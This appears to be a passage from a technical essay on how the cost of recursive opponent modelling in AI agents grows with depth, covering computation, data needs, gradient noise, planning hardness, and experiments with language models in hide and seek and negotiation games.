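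Most of this growth comes from hidden information. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) covers the case in which both agents can see the full state of the environment, so a planner needs only one model of each agent at each level. A level-k plan requires the other agent's plans at all lower levels, which in turn require the first agent's lower-level plans. If the planner stores each plan after solving it, it solves 2k plans in total to reach level k, or 20 for level 10.

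One-shot games are simpler still, because each level adds only one best-response calculation. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested four language models on games designed to give each level a different correct answer. When a prompt described the opponent's depth of reasoning, the models reasoned to the right depth across ten levels. Their errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from miscalculating a best response.

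Deeper reasoning can gain a player nothing, even when it takes little computation. In one of these games, five players sit in a ring and choose numbers from 1 to 20, with bonuses for choosing exactly 3 less than one neighbour or exactly 7 more than the other. Starting from 20 at level 0, the best responses at successive levels are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 and then 20 again. A level-10 player therefore makes the same choice as a level-0 player.

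### What a recursive learner has to remember

The k-ToM agents that Devaine and colleagues studied come closer to learning awareness because they predict how an opponent learns. "ToM" stands for "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others believe and intend. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used these agents as opponents for language models in hide and seek and recorded the numbers each agent carries from one round to the next. A level 0 agent carries 2 numbers, a level 1 agent carries 13 and a level 2 agent carries 37.

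These counts fit a pattern in which each agent stores a copy of the state of every agent below it, plus 11 more numbers for each copy. Level 1 then needs 2 + 11 = 13 numbers, and level 2 needs 2 + 13 + 22 = 37. If the pattern continues, level 3 needs 85, level 4 needs 181, and each further level slightly more than doubles the total. Level 10 would need 12,277 numbers, or about 100 kilobytes.

The agents can't save space by storing only their current forecast. Xie and colleagues constructed pairs of states that gave the same forecast but led to different updates after the next move. The numbers an agent stores beyond its forecast determine how it will revise its view, so an opponent needs them to predict the agent's learning.

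The table shows how the computation each method needs grows with depth. Each row has its own unit, so the table doesn't show which method needs more computation. The LOLA figures are based on the assumption that each differentiation doubles the work, and the k-ToM figures for depths 3 and 10 are extrapolations.

| Method | Unit | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, one-shot game | Best responses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
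| Nested planning, state visible | Plans | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| k-ToM agents | Stored numbers | 13 | 37 | 85 | 12,277 |
| Higher-order LOLA | Evaluations of the return | 6 | 14 | 30 | 4,094 |
| Nested planning, private beliefs, 100 samples | Models to solve | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10²⁰ |

### Methods without a charge for each order

Some learners avoid this growth in computation. COLA solves the consistency equations directly and never needs more than second derivatives. Training it takes computation, but it has no setting for the order of awareness, so there is no higher order that would require more. A developer could also spread the cost of training over many copies of an agent.

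M-FOS needs only first derivatives, and its genetic-algorithm version needs none for the shaper. Most of its computation goes into simulating the opponent. If each of its 2,048 candidates plays one meta-game of 100 opponent updates, one generation of the search takes 204,800 updates. That may be more work than calculating LOLA to order 10 in a small game. But following an opponent for 200 updates instead of 100 only about doubles the work, whereas going from order 100 to order 200 by nested differentiation would multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰. Cheaper computation therefore helps an agent follow its opponent's learning for longer far more than it helps it nest more assumptions.

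The second premise, that computation is the main burden of greater depth for AI agents, holds only for some combinations of agent and method. It holds for planners that must model private beliefs, and perhaps for very large networks that differentiate through their opponents. It doesn't hold for small games, where computing ten orders is already practical, or for methods such as COLA, which need substantial computation but no more of it at higher orders.

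### Which prices are falling

The price of AI output is falling very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for 0.04 cents a question.

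The rate of decline varies with the task and with how long ago a model first reached a given score. The price fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. When a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

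These figures combine cheaper hardware with better models and software. A language model that reasons about an opponent in words could benefit from all three. A program that runs the LOLA recursion on a fixed network benefits mainly from cheaper hardware. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of computing power. If that compares exponential rates, the price of raw computation falls by a factor of 13^(1/6), or only about 1.5, each year.

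Spending per task has instead risen. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of running frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time, has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year. The models are bigger, and they generate much more text while reasoning about each problem. So the cost of a fixed result can fall sharply while the cost of using the best available model grows. An agent competing against opponents that run the newest models may have to pay that growing cost, because the capabilities that gave it an advantage last year no longer do.

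The rise in spending somewhat supports the argument from cheap computation, since developers evidently buy more reasoning as it gets cheaper. But they don't necessarily get agents that model their opponents more deeply. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek matches, a language model with 3 billion parameters lost an average of 4.9 points per 50-round match as the seeker against a level-2 opponent, while a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family lost 13.0. Another model, playing as the hider, made the winning choice 48.4% of the time with low reasoning effort and 47.7% with high effort.

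### How much depth a price fall buys

Suppose each order costs b times as much as the one before, so that the added cost of moving from order n to order n + 1 is

cₙ = p bⁿ

where p falls in line with the price of computation. Suppose also that the advantage gₙ is the same positive amount g at every order. Another order is worth buying as long as p bⁿ is less than g, so escalation stops at about

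n = log(g/p) / log b

If the price falls by a factor of f each year, the stopping point rises by log f / log b orders a year. With f = 13, that is 1.1 orders a year if b = 10 and 0.56 if b = 100. These values of b are assumptions. In the methods above, b ranges from barely more than 1 to 100 or more, and we can't tell from benchmark prices what it would be for AI agents in commercial use.

| Yearly fall in price | b = 2 | b = 10 | b = 100 |
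|---|---|---|---|
| **13-fold** (fixed benchmark score) | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.56 |
| **4.7-fold** (the same, two years on) | 2.2 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| **1.5-fold** (raw computation, approximate) | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Affordable depth therefore grows linearly as prices fall exponentially. If prices fell 13-fold every year for ten years, computation would become about 138 billion times cheaper, which would add 11 orders with b = 10. At the approximate rate at which raw computation gets cheaper, one more order would take more than five years. Higher stakes have the same effect as lower prices, so an agent handling deals worth ten times as much could afford one more order when b = 10.

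The assumption that every order earns the same advantage is generous. If each order earns half as much as the last, the stopping condition becomes p bⁿ = g/2ⁿ, and the yearly gain falls to log f / log(2b). With f = 13 and b = 10, the gain drops from 1.1 orders a year to 0.86. Halving the benefit makes little difference here because the cost already grows tenfold with each order. It matters more when the cost only doubles (b = 2), where the gain drops from 3.7 orders a year to 1.9.

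In both calculations, depth still increases without limit given enough time, because the benefit of each further order shrinks but never reaches zero. The formula stops applying at the first order whose benefit is zero or negative, which was order 2 in the experiment by Foerster and colleagues. So the third premise is true, but it leads to endless escalation only if the fourth is also true.

### Competing uses of computation and time

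An agent's owner could use the same computation for something else. By the rough count above, an order-2 update takes 14 evaluations and a LOLA update takes 6, so a developer who stays at order 1 can run 2.3 times as many updates for the same money. Cheaper computation lowers the price of both by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. A positive gain from deeper awareness is therefore not enough to justify it, because the owner must gain more than the best alternative use of the computation would provide.

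Wider search is one such alternative. M-FOS agents trained with a genetic algorithm had an advantage of 0.36 a round in a population of LOLA agents, while the order-2 agent had a disadvantage of 0.13. The experiments used different settings, but a developer choosing between the two methods would have little reason to pay for order 2.

The opportunity cost would eventually vanish if every other use of computation ran into diminishing returns and supply kept growing. The market shows no sign of this yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated the same month, reports that demand still exceeds supply. In such a market, computation used for another order of awareness displaces other work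 that somebody was willing to pay for.

Some agents also reach a time limit before they reach a cost limit. Nested backward passes have to run one after another, so buying more chips doesn't speed them up the way it speeds up independent calculations. *Agents That Model Agents* (2026) proposes a design for software agents that manage future 6G mobile networks and have to respond in near-real time. The design sets the depth of recursion at two levels, based on weighing strategic advantage against computation within a time budget.

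Computation is only part of the reason for stopping at the second level. Each further level of modelling loses information, and an agent can check predictions against its own network measurements only down to the second level. Faster chips would let an agent compute more in the same time, but they wouldn't make a third level any easier to check.

### Planning that may stay hard at any price

The price calculation assumes that each order costs a fixed multiple of the one before. For some planning problems, the computation required may grow so quickly with the size of the game that no realistic fall in price would offset the growth. This can happen even at order 1, against a naive learner whose rule the agent knows perfectly.

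Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, studied an "optimiser" that plays T rounds against a learner using Hedge, a standard algorithm also known as multiplicative weights. Hedge keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and plays each action with a probability proportional to

e^(η × total)

where η is the learning rate. The optimiser knows this rule, the learning rate and both players' payoffs. It has to find the sequence of actions that earns it the most over all T rounds, taking into account how each action changes what the learner does later.

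The hardness result assumes that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Assos and colleagues show that if they differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within cT of the best possible total reward, where T is the number of rounds and c is a fixed positive number, ignoring terms that grow more slowly than T. So in the worst games, any such algorithm falls short of the best possible reward by at least a fixed average amount per round, however long the interaction lasts.

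The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which every road has length 1 or 2, into a game. The optimiser's actions correspond to roads, and a planner that could always find a nearly optimal sequence of actions could also find a nearly optimal tour. Computer scientists already knew that finding such a tour is hard if P ≠ NP.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result beyond Hedge to a wide class of learners that rarely play an action once its total payoff falls far enough behind another's. The result holds even if the optimiser may randomise in every round and only has to compete with the best sequence of fixed actions, so a developer can't avoid the difficulty by giving it more flexible moves.

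Zero-sum games are much easier because the optimiser can play the best response to the learner's current mix of actions in each round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that its total shortfall from the best possible plan is then no larger than the bound on the learner's regret. Regret is how much more the learner could have gained by playing its best single action throughout. For a no-regret learner, the bound on regret becomes negligible per round as the game gets longer. An agent that knows such a learner's current mix can therefore get nearly everything available without planning ahead, even though zero-sum games were the ones in which deeper reasoning seemed most likely to keep helping.

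The hardness results concern worst cases in games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. They do not rule out good plans in typical games, and Assos and colleagues list several easy cases, including games with two actions per player, learners with a small memory, and certain auctions and contracts. The results also don't limit how many assumptions an agent can nest. They suggest that in large games an agent could keep improving its play against naive learners for a long time, so it has another use for cheap computation besides moving to order 2.

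The theorem of Assos and colleagues and its extension assume only that P ≠ NP, so they rule out only polynomial-time planners. A slower planner that still takes much less than exponential time could exist.

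## What deeper awareness costs in interaction data and noise

The hardness results for planning assumed an agent that already knows its opponent's payoffs and learning rule. Most agents would have to work these out by playing, and every game takes both players' time. A faster processor lets an agent analyse its past games more thoroughly, but it can't make a trading partner negotiate more often. If deeper awareness requires much more interaction, that requirement could remain the main limit even when computation is cheap.

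### How many games a shaper needs

M-FOS learns from experience how to steer an opponent, so the amount of data it needs can be measured in games. An agent's sample complexity is the number of interactions it needs to learn a policy of a given quality. Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) derived an upper bound on it in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*. M-FOS is hard to analyse because policies vary continuously, so they built a version called R-FOS that rounds policies to points on a grid and stores what it learns in a table. R-FOS plays against a naive learner.

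R-FOS fills in the table with an existing algorithm called R-MAX, which counts how often the agent has tried each choice in each situation. Until that count reaches a threshold, R-MAX treats the choice as earning the highest possible reward, so the agent keeps trying it. After that, it uses the measured average. With S situations and A choices, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best policy grows at most in proportion to S²A, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the required accuracy and how heavily future rewards count.

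The bound is exponential because of the number of situations. In one version of R-FOS, a situation is the recent history of play. If the game has k combinations of state and action and n players, there are kⁿʰ possible histories of h steps, and the bound grows with the square of that number, k²ⁿʰ. In a single round of matching pennies, k and n are both 2, so each extra step of history multiplies the bound by 16. A third player would raise that factor to 64. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player who remembers one round has five states and two actions, so k is 10 and the factor is 10,000.

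Fung and colleagues tested the prediction in matching pennies with histories of 2, 3 and 4 steps, running each three times. To keep the table small, they let R-FOS choose heads or tails directly rather than a whole policy. They judged the learning curves consistent with a factor of 16, though three history lengths are weak evidence for an exponential law. The other version of R-FOS, which takes both players' full policies as input, did not fit in memory even for this game. With a grid spacing of 0.1, their formulas give up to 2.8 million situations and about 860 choices, for a table of up to 2.4 billion entries.

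The bound is an upper limit for one algorithm that uses tables, which treat each situation separately. Other methods may need far fewer games. A neural network, for example, can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The factor of 16 applies to each step of history, not to each order of learning awareness. The opponent is naive throughout the analysis, so we can't use the bound to estimate how many more games an agent needs to move from order 1 to order 2.

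### Limits for every learner

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved several lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat, for learners whose opponents adapt to them. They measured policy regret, which is how much more a learner would have earned by using the best fixed policy throughout, taking into account how the opponent would have reacted to it. If the opponent remembers everything, there are games in which the average regret per episode never shrinks, because the opponent can base all its later behaviour on what the learner did in the first episode, which the learner can't replay.

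Learning can be slow even when the opponent has a short memory and always reacts in the same way. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed grows with the number of policies available to the learner. With two actions, five situations and four rounds per episode, there are 2²⁰ policies, or just over a million. The problem becomes manageable if the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, because the learner can then generalise from the policies it has tried. A naive gradient learner usually responds this way, but every earlier episode affects its current policy, so it doesn't have the short memory that these guarantees require.

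An agent is also limited by not knowing its opponent's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) considers an agent that knows its opponent has one of two payoff tables and uses some no-regret algorithm. The paper compares the agent's payoff with what it could get by committing to one mixture of actions and letting the opponent find its best response. For some pairs of tables, whatever method the agent uses, some no-regret algorithm for the opponent makes the agent fall short of that benchmark by a fixed amount per round under one of the tables. More computation wouldn't help, because the agent lacks the information to tell which table the opponent has.

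Knowing something about the opponent's learning rule can be enough to overcome this. Zhang and colleagues show, for instance, that if an opponent has two actions and improves its own payoff at every step, an agent can learn the opponent's payoffs and then steer it. This may take a long time if the opponent responds slowly. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), a method that needs to observe Q best responses may take a number of rounds exponential in Q against a general no-regret learner.

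An agent still needs data even when it can pay others to reveal their preferences. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) studies a mediator who offers players payments and watches how they respond. To learn the players' payoffs to within an error of ε, the mediator needs data proportional to 1/ε², and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about a hundred times the data. The requirement also grows with the number of possible joint actions, which doubles with each additional player who has two actions.

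### Why higher derivatives are noisier

An agent that nests its assumptions explicitly has a further problem, because it needs higher derivatives of the players' returns. Without an exact formula for the returns, it has to estimate these derivatives from games. The usual method uses the identity

dᵏE[R]/dθᵏ = E[R × (dᵏp/dθᵏ)/p]

where R is the return from a game, θ is a policy parameter and p is the probability of the moves that the players made. The agent plays many games and averages the quantity in the brackets on the right. The average is correct in the long run for any k, but estimation variance, the random error from using a limited number of games, grows quickly with k.

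Suppose a player cooperates with probability ½ + θ in each of ten rounds, and θ is currently 0. At the end, the player receives +1 or −1 by luck. The player's choices don't affect the expected return, so every derivative of that return with respect to θ is zero, and any nonzero estimate is noise.

| Derivative | Standard error from one game | Games needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
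| **First** | 6.3 | 4,000 |
| **Second** | 54 | 288,000 |
| **Third** | 526 | 27.6 million |

The first derivative has one term of size 2 for each of the ten rounds. The second has one term of size 8 for each of the 45 pairs of rounds, and the third has one term of size 48 for each of the 120 groups of three rounds. At one game a day, a LOLA agent would need almost 800 years to estimate the second derivative this accurately, and an order-2 agent would need about 76,000 years to estimate the third.

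Because of this kind of noise, Foerster and colleagues tested order 2 only with exact values. They also tested LOLA with sampled games, in batches of 4,000. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.17 a round with sampling, compared with −1.06 with exact values, and the share playing tit-for-tat fell from 81% to 66.4%. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 with either method. Sampling noise therefore reduced the benefit of LOLA even in a game this small.

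Better estimators can reduce the noise. *DiCE* (2018) corrected earlier methods that left out terms or got them wrong when software differentiated an estimate more than once. But its estimates were still very noisy, as Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019) noted in *Loaded DiCE*. They reduced the noise by replacing some sampled rewards with learned predictions of future reward, and added a setting that gives less weight to the effects of actions further in the past. Both changes can introduce bias, which makes the estimate wrong on average, however many games the agent plays. Computation can help train a more accurate predictor, but the predictor also needs data.

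### The price of inferring the opponent

In those LOLA experiments, each agent could read the other's policy parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tried an "opponent modelling" version, in which each agent had to estimate those parameters by finding the values that made the opponent's observed actions most likely. It gave priority to recent play because the opponent was still learning. The agent then used the estimate in the LOLA update as if it were the opponent's real policy.

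They tested this version in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. Picking up any coin earns a point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. Both do best if each collects only its own colour. Naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately, so about half matched their own colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters, this fell to about 60%.

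Having to infer the opponent's parameters removed about two thirds of the gain from cooperation. If a share q of the coins goes to the agent of the same colour, the two agents together gain an average of 2q − 1 points per coin, which is 0.6 at 80%, 0.2 at 60% and zero at 50%.

Part of the problem is that an agent can't identify its opponent's exact network parameters by observing more games, because different parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, rearranging the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not what the network does. Foerster and colleagues attribute the worse results to errors in the estimated parameters, which made the gradients noisier and more biased. An order-2 agent would have an even harder task, since its opponent's LOLA update would depend on what that opponent had inferred about the agent.

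Some later methods don't need the opponent's parameters. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the opponent favours actions from which it expects more reward. The agent estimates how its own behaviour changes those expected rewards, so it can make cooperation more attractive without predicting a parameter update. In the Coin Game, pairs of LOQA agents averaged a reward of about 0.3, close to the 0.35 that unconditional cooperators get. Training took two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight hours for POLA, a method based on LOLA. But each batch contained 8,192 games of 50 steps, or about 410,000 steps of play. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces the opponent's parameters with a belief described by a few numbers, and assumes that the agent knows how the opponent updates that belief.

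### Learning awareness with first derivatives only

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* presents COALA-PG, a method that avoids the noise of higher derivatives. Like M-FOS, it needs only first derivatives because it treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. The agent's network takes the full history as input, and the agent updates the network only when the series of games ends.

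The main difficulty is deciding how much credit to give each action. Opponents usually learn from a batch of games played in parallel. In a batch of 100, an action in one game has only a small effect on the opponent's next update, but that update changes how the opponent plays in all 100 games that follow. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with later rewards averaged over the whole batch. It divides the remaining reward from the current game by 100 and adds up the results across games, so that the effect on the opponent's learning doesn't disappear in a large batch. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game, which can hide the benefit of shaping.

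In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners by defecting little at first and exploiting them near the end. In mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other, but the same network trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting. Each experiment used five training runs.

COALA-PG also did better than earlier methods in a more complicated game called CleanUp-lite. Two players collect apples, which grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Each player prefers that the other clean it, and either can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. COALA-PG agents got naive opponents to clean more and zap less, and these opponents earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with the other methods.

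COALA-PG assumes that the opponent's learning rule stays the same, and its agents failed to cooperate in groups without naive learners. It also needs many games, because each training example is a whole series of games in which an opponent learns.

Even without noise, looking further ahead isn't always worthwhile. In another experiment in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, pairs of LOLA agents used exact returns and anticipated several naive updates by the opponent instead of one. They cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead, but when they looked many updates ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned less.

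### When computation can replace real games

Developers can avoid most of these data requirements if they have a copy of the opponent and know how it learns. They can then run as many simulated games as their computing resources allow. Experiments with M-FOS and COALA-PG depend on this. The naive learner starts over for each new series of games, so the shaper can try a different approach on the same opponent. A real trading partner would be unlikely to agree to this.

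With a perfect copy, computation limits the number of games, so falling prices help again, though perhaps slowly. If each extra step of history really took 16 times as many games, and raw computation became 1.5 times cheaper each year, prices would have to fall for almost seven years to offset the cost of one more step.

Usually the agent has no copy of the other agent and must build an imitation from what it has observed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, tested this with language models in two repeated negotiation games. In the first, a seller with a production cost of 43 bargains with a buyer who can pay up to 63, so a deal creates a surplus of 20 for them to divide. In the second, two agents trade resources that they value differently. Each negotiation lasts at most ten turns, and both sides can see the earlier ones.

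Before each move, the agent did the following:

1. It came up with five strategies and wrote a possible message for each.
2. A separate language model read the history and played the opponent. When unsure, it assumed the response that was best for the agent.
3. The agent simulated the rest of the negotiation after each message and sent the one that led to the highest reward.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives, using three language models in two roles in each game and averaging over ten runs. The method had the highest average reward in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though some of the differences were well within the margin of error. The models' ordinary "thinking" mode was much less reliable, and in four of the eight comparisons that included it, it did worse than the same model without it. Extra computation helped more when the agent used it to simulate the opponent.

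The benefit of simulating more candidate messages levelled off for some models. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the improvement in reward was 4.3 with two candidates and 12.1 with four, then stayed between 11.6 and 12.9 with six to ten. Simulating four candidates used about 11 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as the basic agent, and simulating ten used about 29 times as many. Llama 3.3 continued to improve slightly up to ten candidates.

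The simulated opponent became more accurate as the agent completed more real negotiations, so computation did not entirely replace real interaction. Liu and colleagues also proved that, if rewards range from 0 to 1, the predicted value of a plan is wrong by at most the sum of the simulated opponent's errors over its remaining turns. An error of 0.05 on each of five turns could therefore shift the prediction by up to 0.25.

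This bound covers a single negotiation, whereas opponent shaping depends on how one negotiation changes the next. The agent simulates its opponent by imitating the opponent's average past behaviour, which it treats as fixed. The method still did well against the real opponents in the experiment, which adapted between negotiations. But the agent used a lot of computation only to respond to them, and never simulated how its current offer would affect what they learned.

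To practise shaping in simulation, the agent needs a simulated opponent that learns the way the real one does. A record of the real opponent's moves may not be enough to build one, since two learners can behave identically now and still respond differently to the next game. The agent can find out which kind it faces only by playing the real opponent and watching how it changes. Computation can therefore replace real interaction only to the extent that the simulated opponent learns like the real one.

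## How deep models of an opponent go wrong

An agent that simulates its opponent depends on the simulation being right. Brittleness is the payoff an agent loses when its opponent differs from the one it assumed. A wrong model and noise both make predictions worse, but more data reduces the noise and may not correct the model.

Suppose an opponent in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails, while the agent assumes that it picks heads with some fixed probability. After 10,000 rounds, the agent puts this probability at 50%, give or take half a percentage point. The estimate is precise, but the agent still wins only half the time against a fully predictable opponent. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, because the truth isn't among the possibilities it allows. A faster computer would help only if the agent used it to consider other kinds of model.

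### One level too deep

Hide and seek is the same game as matching pennies. The seeker gets 1 if the two choices match and −1 if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite. Suppose level-0 players always choose heads, and each higher-level player best-responds to a player in the other role who is one level below.

| Level | Seeker chooses | Hider chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | heads | heads |
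| **1** | heads | tails |
| **2** | tails | tails |
| **3** | tails | heads |
| **4** | heads | heads |
| **5** | heads | tails |

Against a level-2 hider, a level-3 seeker has the right model and wins every round. A level-4 seeker expects a level-3 hider, chooses heads and loses every round. A level-2 seeker also has the wrong model, but wins because level-1 and level-2 hiders happen to make the same choice. Against a level-1 hider, a level-3 seeker wins despite being one level too deep, while a level-1 seeker, who is one level too shallow, loses. Across hiders of levels 0 to 3, a seeker who is off by one level in either direction earns an average of zero, the same as tossing a coin. A seeker who is off by two levels always loses.

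A newcomer that reasons one level deeper than a uniform population models every opponent correctly, but in a mixed population it may model some of them incorrectly. If half the hiders are at level 0 and half at level 2, a level-1 seeker and a level-3 seeker each win half their games and earn zero on average.

A longer chain of assumptions is also more likely to contain a false one. An order-3 agent has to be right about its opponent's payoffs and learning rule, about what the opponent assumes about the agent, and about what the opponent thinks the agent assumes about the opponent. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, five will all be true 59% of the time, and ten will all be true 35% of the time. In practice the assumptions may tend to be true or false together, which would raise both figures.

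A prediction can still be right when it rests on false assumptions. In hide and seek, if each false assumption reverses the predicted move, two of them cancel out. With five assumptions, the prediction is then right 66% of the time, and the agent earns an average of 0.33 a round, compared with 0.80 when it relies on a single assumption. Careful calculation can prevent slips in reasoning, like those in the centipede-game models, but it can't correct a false assumption.

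### The arrogance of LOLA agents

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that it can steer the other without having to adapt to being steered in return. Willi and colleagues describe this arrogance.

A single step of the Tandem game, where each player picks a number and a large sum hurts both, shows the effect. Both players start at 0.5, where each gets a return of 0. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, a LOLA agent raises its number by 0.04. It expects its opponent to respond by lowering its own number by 0.008, which would give the agent a return of 0.015. But the opponent is also a LOLA agent and raises its number by 0.04, so each gets a return of −0.086. The crashes between LOLA agents in Chicken probably have the same cause, since each commits to driving straight as if the other would swerve.

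A false assumption can also be harmless. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents each wrongly assume the other is a naive learner, yet they earn −1.04 a round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. The tit-for-tat strategy they learn leads a naive learner to cooperate, and it also works well against another tit-for-tat player. The harm from a wrong model therefore depends on whether the behaviour it produces also suits the real opponent.

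Even partners with identical interests can fail when they make wrong assumptions about each other. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents choose between two options for 15 rounds. Both agents earned 5 points whenever they chose differently, and each game began just after they had chosen the same option. The agents reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, and those at level 0 treated the partner as part of the environment.

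When the agents could see only the partner's last move, pairs one level apart scored the maximum of 75 points and all other pairs scored 0. Two level-1 agents, for example, each expected the other to switch after a failure, so neither did. A level-2 agent did no better with a level-0 partner than a level-0 agent did. In a version with three options, where any two different choices succeeded and the agents behaved more randomly, pairs that weren't one level apart averaged between 35 and 66 points.

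### Language models in hide and seek

A developer can easily get more reasoning from a language model by using a larger one or letting it think longer. Xie and colleagues tested whether this improves play against an opponent that is also learning. The models played hide and seek against programs in sets of 20 matches, each 50 rounds long. The researchers could read the programs' beliefs and move probabilities exactly. The programs included k-ToM agents at levels 0, 1 and 2 and simpler ones, such as one that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one. A player who chooses moves by coin toss scores zero on average against all of them.

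Several models did worse against the level-2 opponent, which can exploit any pattern in their choices, than they would have by flipping a coin. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 11.1 points a match as the hider, while the 72-billion-parameter model lost 16.1. The larger model also lost more as the seeker. Changing the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B made almost no difference to its play as the hider.

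When Google's Gemma 4 reasoned before choosing, its share of winning choices as the hider rose from 31.4% to 48.2%, so it still won only about as often as a coin flip would. The two runs also used different software, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. The same model could exploit a simple pattern, scoring 43.9 out of a possible 50 against the program that repeats winning moves.

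Xie and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 on records of past play to separate errors in inferring an opponent's beliefs from errors in using them. For 54 decisions from six matches, they gave the model either its own earlier estimate of the opponent's belief or the opponent's true belief. The model chose the best action 66.7% of the time with its own estimates and 96.3% of the time with the true beliefs.

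In a separate test on 24 matches, GPT-5.4's own estimates of the opponent's belief had a root-mean-square error of 16 percentage points, compared with 11 for a constant guess of 50%. Calculation was not the main obstacle, because when Xie and colleagues supplied the opponent's exact updating rules, GPT-5.4 predicted the opponent's move probabilities to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, asking GPT-5.4 to estimate the opponent's belief along with its forecast did not reliably improve the results. In a small pilot, asking for a further layer of belief gave mixed results.

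When GPT-5.4 had to write down the opponent's strategy and likely next move before choosing its own, its score against the level-2 opponent rose by 9.0 points a match as the hider and by 1.7 as the seeker, though the smaller gain could be chance. The same format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by about 27 to 32 points a match against the program that repeats winning moves. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to forecast moves did well when the researchers gave it the opponent's type and settings, but its mean squared error more than quadrupled when it had to infer them from past play.

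These results come from one game with two actions, where a simple reactive rule and a detailed model of the opponent can lead to the same move. The samples are small, many of the comparisons between model sizes and effort settings mix old and new runs, and GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models. The experiment with supplied beliefs is the most informative because it changes only the information the model is given about its opponent.

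### More reasoning in other games

Zhang and Sarkar found a similar gap between using information about an opponent and inferring it. The four language models they tested could reason to roughly the right depth when told the opponent's level, but their accuracy at inferring that level from 30 past moves varied widely between games, even when the moves contained little randomness. Accuracy was 80% to 91% in one number-choosing game, 55% to 66% in the ring game, 10% to 18% in an auction, and below 3% in a bargaining game. All four models were more accurate in trials where they mentioned in their written reasoning what the opponent expected them to do, though this doesn't prove that writing it down caused the improvement.

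An opponent's past moves sometimes can't reveal its level. Zhang and Sarkar give the example of two players dividing a pool of items. If a level-0 player claims a certain bundle, a level-1 player claims everything else, and a level-2 player claims what the level-1 player leaves, which is the original bundle. An observer can't tell level 0 from level 2 however many such games it watches.

An agent's own behaviour can also hide the evidence it needs. Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in 250 iterated prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they measured its estimate of the opponent's strategy. Reasoning generally made the model better at identifying its opponent and choosing the best action, which is evidence for extra computation.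 But the model's confidence also rose as a game went on, whether or not its estimate was right.

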